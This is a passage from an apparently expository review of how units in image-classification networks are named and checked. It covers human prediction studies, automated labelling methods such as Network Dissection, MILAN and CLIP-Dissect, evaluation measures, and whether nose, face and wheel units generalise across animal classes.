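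People achieved part of that 80% without understanding what activates the unit. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on two of the nine networks, but replaced the strongest example images with images from the middle of each unit's ranking. The middle images convey almost nothing about the unit, yet people still scored above the 50% expected from guessing. They could use the weakest images to rule out one of the two answers. If those images all show corn, for instance, the photograph with corn is probably the wrong choice.

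| Experiment | Network | Examples shown | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | GoogLeNet | 9 strongest and 9 weakest photographs | 92% |
| | GoogLeNet | The same numbers of synthetic images | 82% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment | GoogLeNet | 1 strong photograph, no weak ones | 73% |
| | GoogLeNet | 1 strong synthetic image, no weak ones | 64% |
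| Zimmermann and colleagues | ResNet-50 | 9 strongest and 9 weakest photographs | 83% |
| | ViT-B/32 (a vision transformer) | 9 strongest and 9 weakest photographs | 80% |
| Colin and colleagues, control | ResNet-50 | 9 middling and 9 weakest photographs | 60.0% |
| | ViT-B/32 | 9 middling and 9 weakest photographs | 53.6% |

The control also reverses the order of the two networks. ResNet-50 had the higher score, but the transformer was further above its own control.

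All these figures come from pairs of images at opposite extremes. To test how far people's understanding extended, Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same examples but chose less extreme test images for ResNet-50 and a version of it trained on the larger image set. When the more active image came from the 99th percentile instead of the very top, accuracy dropped sharply with photographs and fell almost to 50% with synthetic images. Accuracy kept falling at the 95th and 85th percentiles, and units that were easy at the extremes were not reliably easy with less extreme images.

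This is the most direct evidence that names based on a unit's top images fail on ordinary ones, but it is less decisive for units that detect rare parts. Suppose a unit fires only on cats' noses, and one image in 200 shows a cat's nose. Those images are the top 0.5% by activation, so an image at the 99th percentile contains no cat's nose. People would have to guess even though "cat's nose" was the right name. A dog-nose unit would have this problem less, since ImageNet has so many dogs. Zimmermann and colleagues defend the harder test by noting that activations decline smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. But the images could still stop showing the same thing as activations decline.

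### Asking where and what

People can choose correctly between two whole photographs without knowing which part a unit responds to. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a more direct test, in which 174 people saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different area hidden, and judged which copy would activate a unit more. If one copy hides a bird's beak and the other its wing, knowing only that the unit responds to birds does not help. Participants' success differed significantly depending on which type of synthetic image, if any, they had studied beforehand.

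For their main experiment, Colin and colleagues dropped the choice between two images. They tested six vision transformers, two trained on class names and four general-purpose models. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were trained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP on images with text. In each model they tested directions rather than single units. A direction is a weighted combination of a layer's units. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to express the layer's activations using only a few directions out of many.

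Participants studied nine photographs that strongly activated a direction, with heatmaps showing where it fired, and a synthetic image made by a newer method that works on transformers. Some participants then clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the direction to fire, and others described the direction in their own words. Colin and colleagues drew the new photographs at random, one from each of 559 broad categories, rather than from the top of a ranking. For each photograph, they tested the three directions that contributed most to the model's classification. After quality checks, they had about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

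A click scored 50 if it landed on a place with average activation and 100 if it landed on the peak. The larger of the two models trained on class names had a median of 86. CLIP and DINOv3 scored about 80, and SigLIP and DINOv2 about 71. People could therefore often tell where a direction would fire on a photograph that nobody had selected for its extreme response. This is more encouraging for naming than the result of the harder version of the two-image test. However, the scores are for directions that matter for the classification, and Colin and colleagues give no separate result for animal parts.

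The written descriptions give weaker support. Colin and colleagues scored them by how well they matched crops from the nine strongest images, so a description that fits only the strongest images would still score well. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions of the same direction were. The larger class-trained model again ranked first and DINOv2 last, although participants were most confident about their descriptions of DINOv2's directions.

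Models whose directions fired in small, confined areas were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between confinement and click scores. That would favour directions for parts such as noses and beaks. But the correlation is based on averages for only six models. Among individual units, Zimmermann and colleagues found no reliable link between how localised a unit's activations were and how well people predicted them.

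## How programs name a unit, and how the name is checked

Naming units by hand is slow and has to be repeated for every new network. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) automates the process with a program called Network Dissection, which uses photographs whose pixels are already labelled. The program compares the area where a unit fires with the area covered by each label, and names the unit after the label that matches best.

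The photographs form a collection called Broden, which combines several older datasets. One of them is PASCAL-Part, the source of the 105 parts in the AlexNet detection test. Broden has labels for 584 kinds of object and 234 kinds of part, as well as for colours, textures, materials and scenes.

For each unit, the program runs the photographs through the network and finds the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions on its feature maps. It enlarges each map to the size of the photograph and marks the pixels above the threshold, which make up the firing region M. The pixels with a given label c make up a second region, L. The program adds up the pixels over all the photographs and calculates the IoU of the two regions:

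IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The label with the highest IoU becomes the unit's name, as long as the score is above 0.04.

That cut-off is low. If the two regions have the same area, they need to share only 8% of it. Unrelated regions would still rarely reach the cut-off, since two that each cover 0.5% of the pixels have an IoU of about 0.0025. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues) shows 30 selected units from three scene-recognition networks, and even these score only between 0.058 and 0.293.

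The fixed threshold also limits the scores of small parts. If noses cover 0.05% of the pixels, even a unit that fires on every nose cannot have an IoU above 0.1, because its firing region covers about 0.5% of the pixels, ten times the area of the noses.

Zhou and colleagues asked people whether the names suited the image patches that activated each unit most. The names fit best in AlexNet's fifth layer, where people could interpret 194 of the 256 units. The researchers list 114 of these under objects and only 16 under parts. The program's name sometimes differed from people's descriptions, as with one fourth-layer unit in a scene-trained AlexNet that the program labelled with the texture "chequered" and people described as "windows".

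### Why the name "nose" does not show whose nose

Broden merges labels that refer to the same thing and ignores positions such as "left". A region that PASCAL-Part calls "left front cat leg" has separate labels in Broden for "cat" and "leg", plus one for its colour. By the same rule, a cat's nose is labelled "cat" and "nose", with no label for "cat nose".

A unit could therefore be named "nose" whether it fires only on cats' noses, only on dogs' noses or on both. Bau and colleagues show a unit named "heads", number 138 in the fifth layer of a scene-trained AlexNet, but readers cannot tell from the name whether it fires on the heads of people, dogs or both. They also cannot work out how many units respond to a part in more than one class by counting the units named after that part.

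Keeping PASCAL-Part's original labels would allow separate scores for "cat nose" and "dog nose". But IoU can still fail to show whether a narrow name or a broad one fits better. Suppose a unit fires on 1,000 pixels, of which 600 show cats' noses, 300 dogs' noses and 100 other things, and no other animals in the photographs have labelled noses.

| Label | Pixels with this label | Pixels with this label where the unit fires | IoU |
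|---|---|---|---|
| Cat nose | 800 | 600 (75%) | 600 / 1,200 = 0.50 |
| Dog nose | 900 | 300 (33%) | 300 / 1,600 = 0.19 |
| Nose | 1,700 | 900 (53%) | 900 / 1,800 = 0.50 |

"Cat nose" and "nose" get the same score. "Nose" covers 90% of the firing region, compared with 60% for "cat nose", but this advantage is offset because the unit misses almost half of the nose pixels and fewer of the cat-nose pixels.

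A different mix of photographs would break the tie. With twice as many dogs and the same threshold, "nose" scores 0.44 and "cat nose" 0.40. With half as many dogs, "cat nose" scores 0.57 and "nose" 0.56. In all three cases the unit fires on 75% of the cat-nose pixels and 33% of the dog-nose pixels, so those two rates describe it better than either name does.

A program can also choose a poor name because a better one is missing from its list. Researchers examining the early layers of GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, found that unit 372 of layer 3b correlated most with "cat" but appeared to detect whiskers pointing to the left. A whisker detector will often fire when a cat is in view, so its activations can match "cat" even though it ignores the rest of the animal. Anyone searching the assigned names for part detectors would miss it. "Left-oriented whiskers" is a human interpretation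 of the unit, with no measured hit rate or false-alarm rate. But the same researchers found other units in that layer that looked like curve or boundary detectors and weakly matched whole objects, even though a layer that early is unlikely to detect whole objects.

### Programs that write descriptions or compare words with pictures

MILAN, the program that Hernandez and colleagues trained on their 60,000 human descriptions, does not choose from a fixed list. It receives the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the firing regions marked. One network estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for that set of images, E. A second network, trained only on the text, estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 likely descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score:

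score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

The second term favours descriptions that are uncommon overall, since a phrase such as "animals" would suit many units. Hernandez and colleagues set its weight, λ, to 0.2 because full weight tended to produce ungrammatical text.

The weight λ also affects how specific the description is. Suppose people would describe a set of images as "noses" with a probability of 10%, compared with 2% for units in general, and the corresponding probabilities for "dog noses" are 6% and 0.2%. With λ at 0.2, "noses" scores −1.52 and "dog noses" −1.57, so MILAN writes "noses". With λ above about 0.22, it would write "dog noses" for the same images.

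MILAN was tested on an ImageNet-trained AlexNet whose units it had not been trained on. Its descriptions matched the human ones with a BERTScore of 0.38, compared with 0.24 for Network Dissection. It also made some plain mistakes. People described one fifth-layer AlexNet unit as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects, but MILAN's description was "noodle dishes".

Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided both pixel labels and human descriptions of units by using CLIP, which can score how well any word matches any picture. Their program has three steps:

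1. CLIP scores every photograph in a large set against every word in a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The program runs the same photographs through the network under study and averages the unit's feature map, which gives one number per photograph.
3. It names the unit with the word whose scores best fit those numbers, giving more weight to the photographs that activate the unit strongly and less credit to words that are likely for any image.

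The photographs need no labels, and users can change the list of words freely. The program named all the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. However, averaging the feature map discards where the unit fired. A unit for cats' noses and a unit for cats' whole faces may both have high averages on photographs of cats facing the camera, and CLIP's score for "cat" also applies to the whole photograph. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that some of their names are at a higher level than the evidence warrants. They rated the names of 500 randomly chosen units and judged 65.5% to be a good match.

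*CFM* (2026) reports a similar weakness in a related method, which names directions found by sparse autoencoders by matching them against CLIP's words. The matching works well for general concepts but fails for fine-grained ones.

### Testing a name on images of the thing it names

The correct name is known for units in a classifier's last layer, because each one stands for a class. Oikarinen and Weng tested CLIP-Dissect and Network Dissection on 267 such units in a scene-recognition network, giving both programs the same list of labels. CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the units exactly right, and Network Dissection 44%. Because these units represent whole scenes, the test gives little evidence of how well either program names units that respond to parts.

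For other units, a tester can use an image generator to produce pictures from the name, then compare the unit's activations on them with its activations on random photographs. *CoSy* (2024) introduced this test, and *LINE* (2026) also uses it to evaluate its own naming program. One score is the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a random photograph does. The other measures how much higher the average activation is for generated pictures.

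Testing a unit on pictures that match its proposed name can expose a wrong name, but a name that is too narrow can easily pass. If a unit responds equally to all noses, pictures of cats' noses will activate it as strongly as pictures of noses in general, so "cat nose" will score as well as "nose". The test doesn't measure the unit's response to noses that the name leaves out, such as dogs' noses.

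### Checking the measures themselves

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines 18 measures of how well a name fits a unit. It begins with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. An imaginary unit fires on the dogs and the cat, so its correct name is "pet".

| Name | Share of the unit's firings that fit the name | Share of pictures fitting the name that make the unit fire | IoU |
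|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first measure cannot tell "pet" from "animal", which is too broad. The second cannot tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU gives "pet" the single highest score. (In the terms used earlier, the first measure is precision and the second is recall. Oikarinen and colleagues use the two words the other way round, because they treat the name as a prediction of when the unit will fire.)

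They then turned this example into two tests. In the first, they randomly deleted half the labels of a unit's correct or best-fitting name, as if the name covered only half as many images. In the second, they added labels to random images until the number of labels doubled. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases. They ran both tests on units and directions from vision and language models, and counted how often the score fell by more than 0.001.

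| Measure | Score fell when the name was too narrow | Score fell when the name was too broad |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the unit's strong firings that fit the name | 98.66% | 0.00% |
| Share of inputs fitting the name that make the unit fire | 45.73% | 99.81% |
| Chance that an input fitting the name activates the unit more than another input does | 52.81% | 99.99% |
| Difference in average activation | 59.81% | 99.34% |
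| IoU | 93.62% | 99.81% |
| Correlation | 99.41% | 99.92% |

The top row is what researchers measure when they show people a unit's strongest images and ask whether a name fits them. The name "animal" could pass that test for a unit that fires only on dogs' noses. The third and fourth rows are the two scores used with generated images, and both often fail to penalise a name that is too narrow. Most failures involved rare concepts, where the many inputs that neither fit the name nor activate the unit can dominate a measure. Parts such as noses are likely to have this problem because they cover few pixels.

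Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient. IoU passes both tests, but in the nose example it gives "cat nose" and "nose" the same score, because neither name fits the unit exactly. Correlation also passes, but it gives about 0.67 for "cat nose" and 0.69 for "nose" if the unit is either on or off and the photographs contain many other pixels. Two measures that pass both tests can therefore disagree about the better name, and a lead of 0.02 is no reason to think that the unit responds equally to cat and dog noses.

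### Asking people about more than the strongest images

A test that passes both checks requires labels showing whether the named thing is present in images that activate the unit weakly, as well as in those that activate it strongly. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, estimated that having people check every image in their set would cost about $600 for each pair of unit and name. They reduced this to 72 cents by using SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, to select the 90 most informative images, then correcting the result for the uneven selection. Two workers checked each image.

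The study covered 100 random units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. Each of five programs named every unit, and the researchers calculated the correlation between each unit's activation and the presence of the thing named.

| Program | Basis for the name | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | Fit to the unit's whole range of activations | 0.178 | 0.151 |
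| CLIP-Dissect | Match with CLIP's scores for words | 0.150 | 0.123 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | Language model's description of the strongest images | 0.158 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | Language model that can also generate and edit test images | 0.122 | 0.094 |
| INVERT | Match with the dataset's class names | 0.126 | 0.077 |

All of these correlations are low. At 0.178, the presence of the named thing accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the unit's activation. The workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which probably lowered the figures somewhat. When the researchers combined the workers' answers with SigLIP's estimates, the scores for Linear Explanations rose to 0.211 and 0.238. But that version of Linear Explanations had also used SigLIP to find its names, so the figures from the workers alone are a fairer comparison. Linear Explanations came first in those too.

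The two programs based on language models did no better than simpler ones. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest this is partly because the programs concentrate on the images that activate a unit most strongly, which leads to names too specific for images that activate it more weakly. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) explores a possible remedy, giving the naming model contrasting examples as well. For a cat-nose unit, a photograph of a dog's nose that leaves the unit inactive would be evidence against the name "nose".

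Network Dissection and MILAN did not reach the human stage of the study. In a preliminary comparison scored by SigLIP, Network Dissection had a correlation of 0.124 on ResNet-50 and 0.034 on the transformer, and MILAN had 0.092 and 0.019. The transformer results are not a fair test of either method, because the units studied gave a single number per image, which the researchers had to copy across a grid to imitate a feature map. Broden also lacks many of the animal species that late ImageNet units respond to.

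For animal parts, the human study has the same limitation as the tests with pairs of whole photographs. Workers marked whether the named thing appeared anywhere in the picture, so "cat" and "cat nose" could score nearly the same. A test of a part name also has to check where in the picture the unit fires. Colin and colleagues show examples of directions that people described accurately but located poorly, and others where the reverse was true.

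### Whether the name would survive a new set of images

A program that compares a unit with thousands of names may find one that fits by luck. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how far a name's score could be from its true value, the one it would have with unlimited images. For IoU, the margin of error is

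r = √( ln(2m/δ) / 2n )

where m is the number of candidate names, n is the number of images in which the unit fires or the named thing appears, and δ is the accepted risk that the error for some name exceeds r. With 1,000 names, a 5% risk and 2,100 such images, r is about 0.05. The chosen name's true IoU could then be up to 0.1 below that of the best name, because the program may have overestimated one and underestimated the other.

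Estimates for rare concepts require larger image sets. In a simulation where the concept appeared in one image out of 1,000, estimates of the hit rate had much larger errors than estimates of precision or IoU. This makes it harder in practice to measure hit rates separately for each animal, since a reliable rate for dogs' noses requires enough labelled dogs' noses.

Yan and colleagues also propose a way to test how much a name depends on the particular images. They draw 100 new sets at random from the original images, allowing repeats, and run the naming program on each. They then collect the most frequent names until these account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. On a ResNet-50, Network Dissection gave more consistent names than CLIP-Dissect, whose names included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues think this may be because Network Dissection uses where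 in the image a unit fires. A consistent name can still be wrong. If "whiskers" is not on the list of possible names, a whisker unit could be named "cat" in all 100 runs.

If the right name is on the list and its true score is higher than every other name's by a fixed margin, there is a provable minimum probability that the collected names include it. This minimum rises with the number of images and the width of the margin. For the unit in the nose example, the margin is zero, so the guarantee does not apply, however many images the tester adds. The 100 runs would probably split between "cat nose" and "nose", which would at least show that the choice was arbitrary.

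Instead of giving a unit a single name, Linear Explanations can describe it as a weighted sum, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In the SigLIP-scored comparison, a version that used ImageNet's class names had a correlation of 0.18 on ResNet-50 with one name per unit and 0.29 with an average of 4.4 names. A sum with a large weight for cats' noses and a smaller one for dogs' noses would describe the example unit better than either name alone, but it requires separate labels for each animal's nose, which Broden does not have.

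## Whether a unit for one animal's part fires on other animals and faces

A unit that fires on 75% of the pixels of cats' noses and 33% of those of dogs' noses, as in the earlier example, could be responding to faces or fur rather than noses. A nose sits in the middle of a face and usually has fur around it. Testing whether a response to one animal's part carries over to another's requires measuring how often the unit fires on each animal when the part is visible, and estimating how often it would fire without the part.

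### Measuring generalisation across classes

The tester can show the network each photograph twice, once unchanged and once with the part covered. If the unit responds to the part, it should fire much less often when the part is hidden, and the size of the drop measures the part's effect. The unit generalises to a second class to the extent that the drop is as large there as in the first.

In the following invented example, a unit seems to detect cats' noses, and the tester uses the same threshold for all the photographs.

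| Class | Fires with nose visible | Fires with nose hidden | Effect of the nose | Share of the effect on cats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats | 80% | 5% | 75 points | 100% |
| Dogs | 60% | 5% | 55 points | 73% |
| People | 10% | 5% | 5 points | 7% |

If v is the rate with the part visible and h the rate with it hidden, the last column is

share kept = (v_B − h_B) / (v_A − h_A)

where A is the class in which the tester found the unit and B is the other class. This unit keeps most of its effect on dogs and almost none on people. A unit that fires on the same part in several classes is a shared part unit, and one that fires on it in one class only is class-bound. The example unit is shared between cats and dogs but does not extend to people, so the percentages describe it better than either term.

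A second unit might also fire on 80% of cats and 60% of dogs when the nose is visible, but on 70% and 52% when it is hidden. This unit carries over well from cats to dogs, but it mostly detects something other than the nose, because seeing the nose adds only 10 percentage points for cats and 8 for dogs.

Covering an animal's nose with a black patch can cause a problem, because the patch itself looks rather like a nose. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues covered parts to measure the fall in class scores, they used the average colour of the images, and they note that the outline of the part remained visible. A careful test would use several colours and textures, and would also cover an area of the same size elsewhere on the face to see how much of the drop in score comes from the patch itself.

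A strict threshold can also make a shared unit look specific to one class. In the earlier example, a unit's activations average 10 for cats and 9 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the unit never fires when the nose is hidden. With a threshold of 8, it fires on 98% of cats and 84% of dogs when the nose is visible, so the effect of hiding the nose is 86% as large for dogs as for cats. With a threshold of 11, it fires on 16% of cats and 2% of dogs, and the effect for dogs is only 14% as large.

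Detecting small effects requires many photographs. With 100 separate photographs for each rate, the 5-point difference for people has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true difference could easily be zero. With 1,000 photographs for each rate, the margin falls to about 2 points.

The meaning of the result also depends on which animals were in the training data. ImageNet has classes for cats and dogs, so training could have shaped a unit to fire on both. An animal absent from the training data is a stricter test because training could not have adapted the unit to it. Even if the training data had no foxes, a dog-nose unit would probably fire on a fox's nose because it looks so much like a dog's. A tapir's nose would show more clearly whether the unit detects noses in general.

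### What training should favour

The small number of filters is one reason to expect shared part units. Another is that ImageNet has only about 1,300 training photographs per class. A unit that is useful for 100 classes, such as a general nose unit, can learn from about 130,000 photographs rather than 1,300.

A unit that responds to several kinds of animal does little to distinguish them. The network turns its class scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. A unit that adds the same amount to every dog breed's score therefore leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged. If a photograph shows a beagle and the network starts by giving each of its 1,000 classes the same probability, the error is 6.9, calculated as −log p, where p is the probability given to the beagle class. A perfect dog-nose unit could rule out everything except,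 say, 100 dog breeds, which would lower the error to 4.6. Only units that respond differently to different breeds can reduce it further.

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) study the units in GoogLeNet and the connections between them. They find it unsurprising that the network develops many units for dog-related features, because an ImageNet network has to tell apart about a hundred kinds of dog. They also mention detectors for floppy ears, which would help to separate a beagle from a husky. Breeds differ in their ears, coats and size, so the network need not rely much on noses to tell them apart.

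If the benefit of sharing outweighs the need to tell breeds apart, a unit found on cats should keep most of its effect on dogs, cows and animals the network has never seen, and a layer should need only a few nose units. If the need to tell breeds apart is stronger, the layer should have many units for dogs' noses, each firing on some breeds and not others, and few for the noses of animals that have only one class. Averaging over all dogs would hide this pattern, because a unit that fires on 90% of beagles' noses and 10% of pugs' noses has the same 50% rate on an even mix of the two as a unit that fires on half of each.

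The same network could have both kinds of unit, with shared ones in the middle layers and more specialised ones later. In AlexNet, combining filters improved part detection much more in the fifth layer than in the first, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues take as a sign that deeper layers have more filters for the parts of particular classes. But the extra filters could instead respond to different views of a part, such as a cat's head from the front and from the side, in which case the improvement would not show whether they also respond to other animals.

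*Bound by semanticity* (2025) observed a similar conflict in a whole network. The study further trained a convolutional network on photographs of 200 bird species, with a setting that controlled how strongly training rewarded similar activations for evolutionary relatives. Networks that generalised better across related birds were worse at identifying individual images, and rewarding similarity more strongly improved results on species left out of training. This supports the idea that the training task determines the balance, but it does not show whether any single unit became more or less specific.

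### Faces of people, cats and lions

Yosinski and colleagues used a webcam to observe a face detector, unit 151 in the fifth layer of a near-copy of AlexNet. The nine images that activated the unit most strongly all show human faces, but it also fired on a cat's face and, in another photograph, on the faces of lions. Labelling it a human-face unit on the basis of those nine images would therefore have been wrong.

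The picture of the cat also strongly activated unit 111 in the same layer. That unit's top nine images all show cats, and its optimised images have catlike fur and ears. The layer therefore seems to have contained both a unit for faces of several species and a more specific unit for cats, as one would expect if training rewards both kinds. But unit 111's top images are no better evidence that it responds to only one class than unit 151's were. To be specific to cats, it would also have to stay inactive on other animals' faces.

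Yosinski and colleagues chose these pictures as illustrations and don't report how often the unit fires on people, cats and lions. A unit that fired on 90% of human faces and 5% of cats' faces could still produce a striking picture of a cat. The pictures also don't show which part of a face matters. Unit 151 might respond only to two eyes above a mouth, which would make it a face unit shared between species rather than a nose unit. Cats and lions both have ImageNet classes, and human faces are common in its photographs, so the network had seen all three in training.

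In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le, Ranzato and colleagues report one unit for human faces and another for cats' faces, which at first seems to be the opposite result. They trained a nine-layer network on single frames from 10 million YouTube videos, without class labels. The network learned to reconstruct its input while keeping its activations sparse. Unlike AlexNet, it had separate weights for each position in the image, so each unit receives input from one fixed area.

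After training, Le and colleagues searched the network for the unit that best separated human faces from random ImageNet pictures. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the most accurate one. They then did the same for cat faces.

| | Human faces | Cats' faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures of faces | 13,026 | 10,000 |
| Random ImageNet pictures | About 24,000 | 18,409 |
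| Accuracy of always answering "no face" | 64.8% | 64.8% |
| Accuracy of the best unit before training | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Accuracy of the best simple filter out of 100,000 | 74.0% | 67.8% |
| Accuracy of the best unit after training | 81.7% | 74.8% |

The trained units did better than the alternatives, but the cat unit was far from a reliable detector. Its accuracy was 74.8% (74.6% in another of the paper's comparisons), which a unit could reach by firing on half of the cat faces and 12% of the other pictures.

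The experiment does not show that either unit was specific to its species, because Le and colleagues did not report the human-face unit's responses to the 10,000 cats or the cat unit's responses to the 13,026 people. Random ImageNet pictures cannot replace that comparison, because if 1% of them showed a cat's face and the human-face unit fired on every one, its accuracy would fall by only about 0.6 percentage points. The best unit for people and the best unit for cats could therefore each have fired on both species, with slightly different preferences.

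A control experiment in the same paper provides better evidence. Le and colleagues removed every training frame in which a face-detection program found a face, then retrained the network. The best unit's accuracy on human faces fell to 72.5%, slightly below that of the best simple filter. Human faces were now nearly a new class for the network, while many videos of cats presumably remained. If the retrained network had a cat-face unit that generalised well to people, the best unit's accuracy should have been higher.

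This is only indirect evidence against a general face unit in that network. Le and colleagues did not report whether the retrained network still had a cat-face unit, and the program may have removed some cats' faces along with the human ones. The result also doesn't show whether a unit for human faces would fire on cats' faces.

### Face units in networks trained without people or animals

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks*, removed animals as well as people from the training images. They trained five convolutional networks (VGG11, VGG13, VGG16, ResNet101 and DenseNet169) on images from Caltech-256, which has 256 object categories. They left out 12 categories that eight assistants had identified as related to people, along with pictures in other categories that included people. One version of the training set kept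 the 48 categories with animals, and the other left out animals too.

Zhao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer of each network to tell human faces from objects, so the units feeding that layer kept the weights they had learned from the object photographs. They counted a unit as a face unit if its activation correlated with correctly recognising faces. They report no significant difference in the share of face units between networks that had seen animals and those that had not. This result suggests that a unit can become useful for recognising human faces without first being an animal-face unit.

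Zhao and colleagues set a low standard for a face unit, however. With 300 face photographs, a correlation of about 0.11 is enough to pass their significance test, so a unit can pass even if it is only weakly related to faces. About 5% of units would pass by chance even if none had any connection with faces. This may explain why they found face units without human faces in training, while the best unit in Le and colleagues' control experiment performed so poorly.

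The paper's comparison between the two training sets also gives the same test statistic, χ² = 6.0, and the same p-value, 0.20, for all five networks. Networks with different numbers of units would be very unlikely to agree like this. A program would produce exactly these values if it treated the three percentages for each condition (face units, object units and units for both) as category names instead of counts, and it would do so for any three different percentages. If that is what happened, the test shows nothing about the effect of animals, and the only evidence left is the similar-looking proportions in the paper's chart.

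Other results suggest that including animals in training had a small effect. People recognise upside-down faces less well than upright ones, and the networks also tended to classify inverted faces as faces less often. This effect was 1.5 percentage points larger on average in networks trained with animal images. Most of the difference came from ResNet101, where it was 8.7 points, and the other four networks showed no significant difference.

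Zhao and colleagues tested the units on human faces, ordinary objects and objects that look like faces, but not on a set of animal faces. Their results therefore concern whether human-face units need experience of animals, not whether such units fire on animals. The usual definition of a face unit doesn't settle this either. According to *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026), researchers define face-selective units in both trained and untrained networks by comparing faces with images that are not faces, a method taken from neuroscience. If the comparison images are houses, cars and chairs, a unit that responds only to people and one that responds to every mammal could both count as face-selective. No known study from 2025 or 2026 selects units in this way and measures their hit rates on the faces of several animals.

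### Wheels and legs

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found that their genetic algorithm had chosen some of the same filters in AlexNet's fifth layer for different classes. When they checked these filters individually, they found that the filters detected equivalent parts well in more than one class, such as the wheels of cars and bicycles. They show detections by three of these filters (133, 141 and 236) and describe some filters as representing a generic part.

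The study in which people named filters gave a more mixed result. Filters that responded to grass in pictures of one class usually did so in other classes photographed outdoors, and colour filters were similarly consistent. Annotators also gave some part filters the same name across classes, such as "wheel" or "leg", but the names for other part filters varied. They linked one filter to wheels in cars, legs in cows and paws in cats, and it may respond to several unrelated things.

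These are real examples of shared part units, but they don't show how much of the response carries over from one class to another. The detection test scored each class separately, using AP, which depends only on the order of the detections within a class. Suppose a filter's activation is around 100 on car wheels, around 5 on bicycle wheels, and lower on everything else in the bicycle pictures. It could score well on both classes, but with a single threshold of 50 it would fire only on car wheels. A separate box correction for each class also helped the filter.

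The published table also doesn't identify which filter achieved the best score for each part. If one filter scored best on both cats' heads and human heads, it would be a good candidate for a shared head unit, but the two scores could equally come from different filters. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues scored every filter on every part, so a table of each filter's scores across all classes would help show whether the same filter responds to both.

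The overlap in the names people gave the filters should also be compared with chance. In the average class, about 7% of the 256 filters have part names, so about one filter would have a part name in both of two classes even if the names were unrelated. One filter with a part name for both cats and dogs would not be surprising, but several filters with the same name for both would be. The paper gives examples of such filters but no count.

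Wheels are also an easy case, because car and bicycle wheels are both circles with a hub at the centre, and the two vehicles can be photographed from the same side. A cat's nose differs from a cow's in size, colour and shape, and a bird's beak differs even more from either. A filter that responds to both kinds of wheel therefore gives little reason to expect that a filter will respond to the noses of different animals. Legs would be a better test, because cow and horse legs differ in ways that a classifier could use, but there are no separate hit rates for legs.

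Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues could have run a stricter test by recording how each filter's activation changed when they blacked out parts. Instead, they recorded the change in the class scores, which depend on all the units together.

### A dog's head from either side

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues trace how GoogLeNet uses units in earlier layers to build a unit that responds to dogs' heads facing either way. Over three layers, one group of units detects dogs' heads and their features facing left, and another detects the same things facing right. The two groups have negative connections to each other, so a strong response to one direction weakens the response to the other. Units in the next stage receive positive connections from both groups and fire on either direction.

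The connections also depend on position. A snout lies on one side of a left-facing head and on the other side of a right-facing one, so the positive weights extend from the centre in different directions for the two groups. This brings both snouts to the same place on the final unit's map. The network could have learned something simpler, such as responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snouts, and Olah and colleagues were somewhat surprised that training had produced two separate routes.

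The final unit is invariant to pose, meaning that it responds to the same kind of head from different angles. A test of generalisation across species would keep the angle the same and change the animal. A unit can generalise in one of these ways without the other. A class-bound unit might fire on dogs from every angle but never on a cat, while another unit might fire on dogs, cats and people, but only when they face the camera.

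The same arrangement could produce a shared part unit. If one unit detected cats' noses and another detected dogs' noses, a unit in the next layer could combine them and fire on both. But it would not detect any feature that the two noses share, so it would fire on a new animal only if one of the earlier units already did. A unit that detects a shape common to many noses might have the same hit rates on cats and dogs, so a test limited to those animals could not distinguish it from the combined unit. However, it should do better on animals the network has never seen.

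Olah and colleagues support their account of the dog-head unit with optimised images, photographs that activate it and its connections to other units. They also suggest using a 3D model to generate pictures of a dog's head from different angles. The same method could produce pictures of dog, cat, bear and human heads at the same angle and size, in the same light. *Zoom In* does not report a comparison of the unit's responses to such pictures.

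### Beaks across bird species, and noses

The closest test for beaks used a network similar to AlexNet and trained on ImageNet. Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, searched it for units that follow the parts of birds, using 11,788 photographs of 200 species with the position of each part marked. They took the 256 units of the fifth layer after pooling and worked through the following steps:

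1. For each unit and photograph, they calculated how much a small change in each pixel would change the unit's activations.
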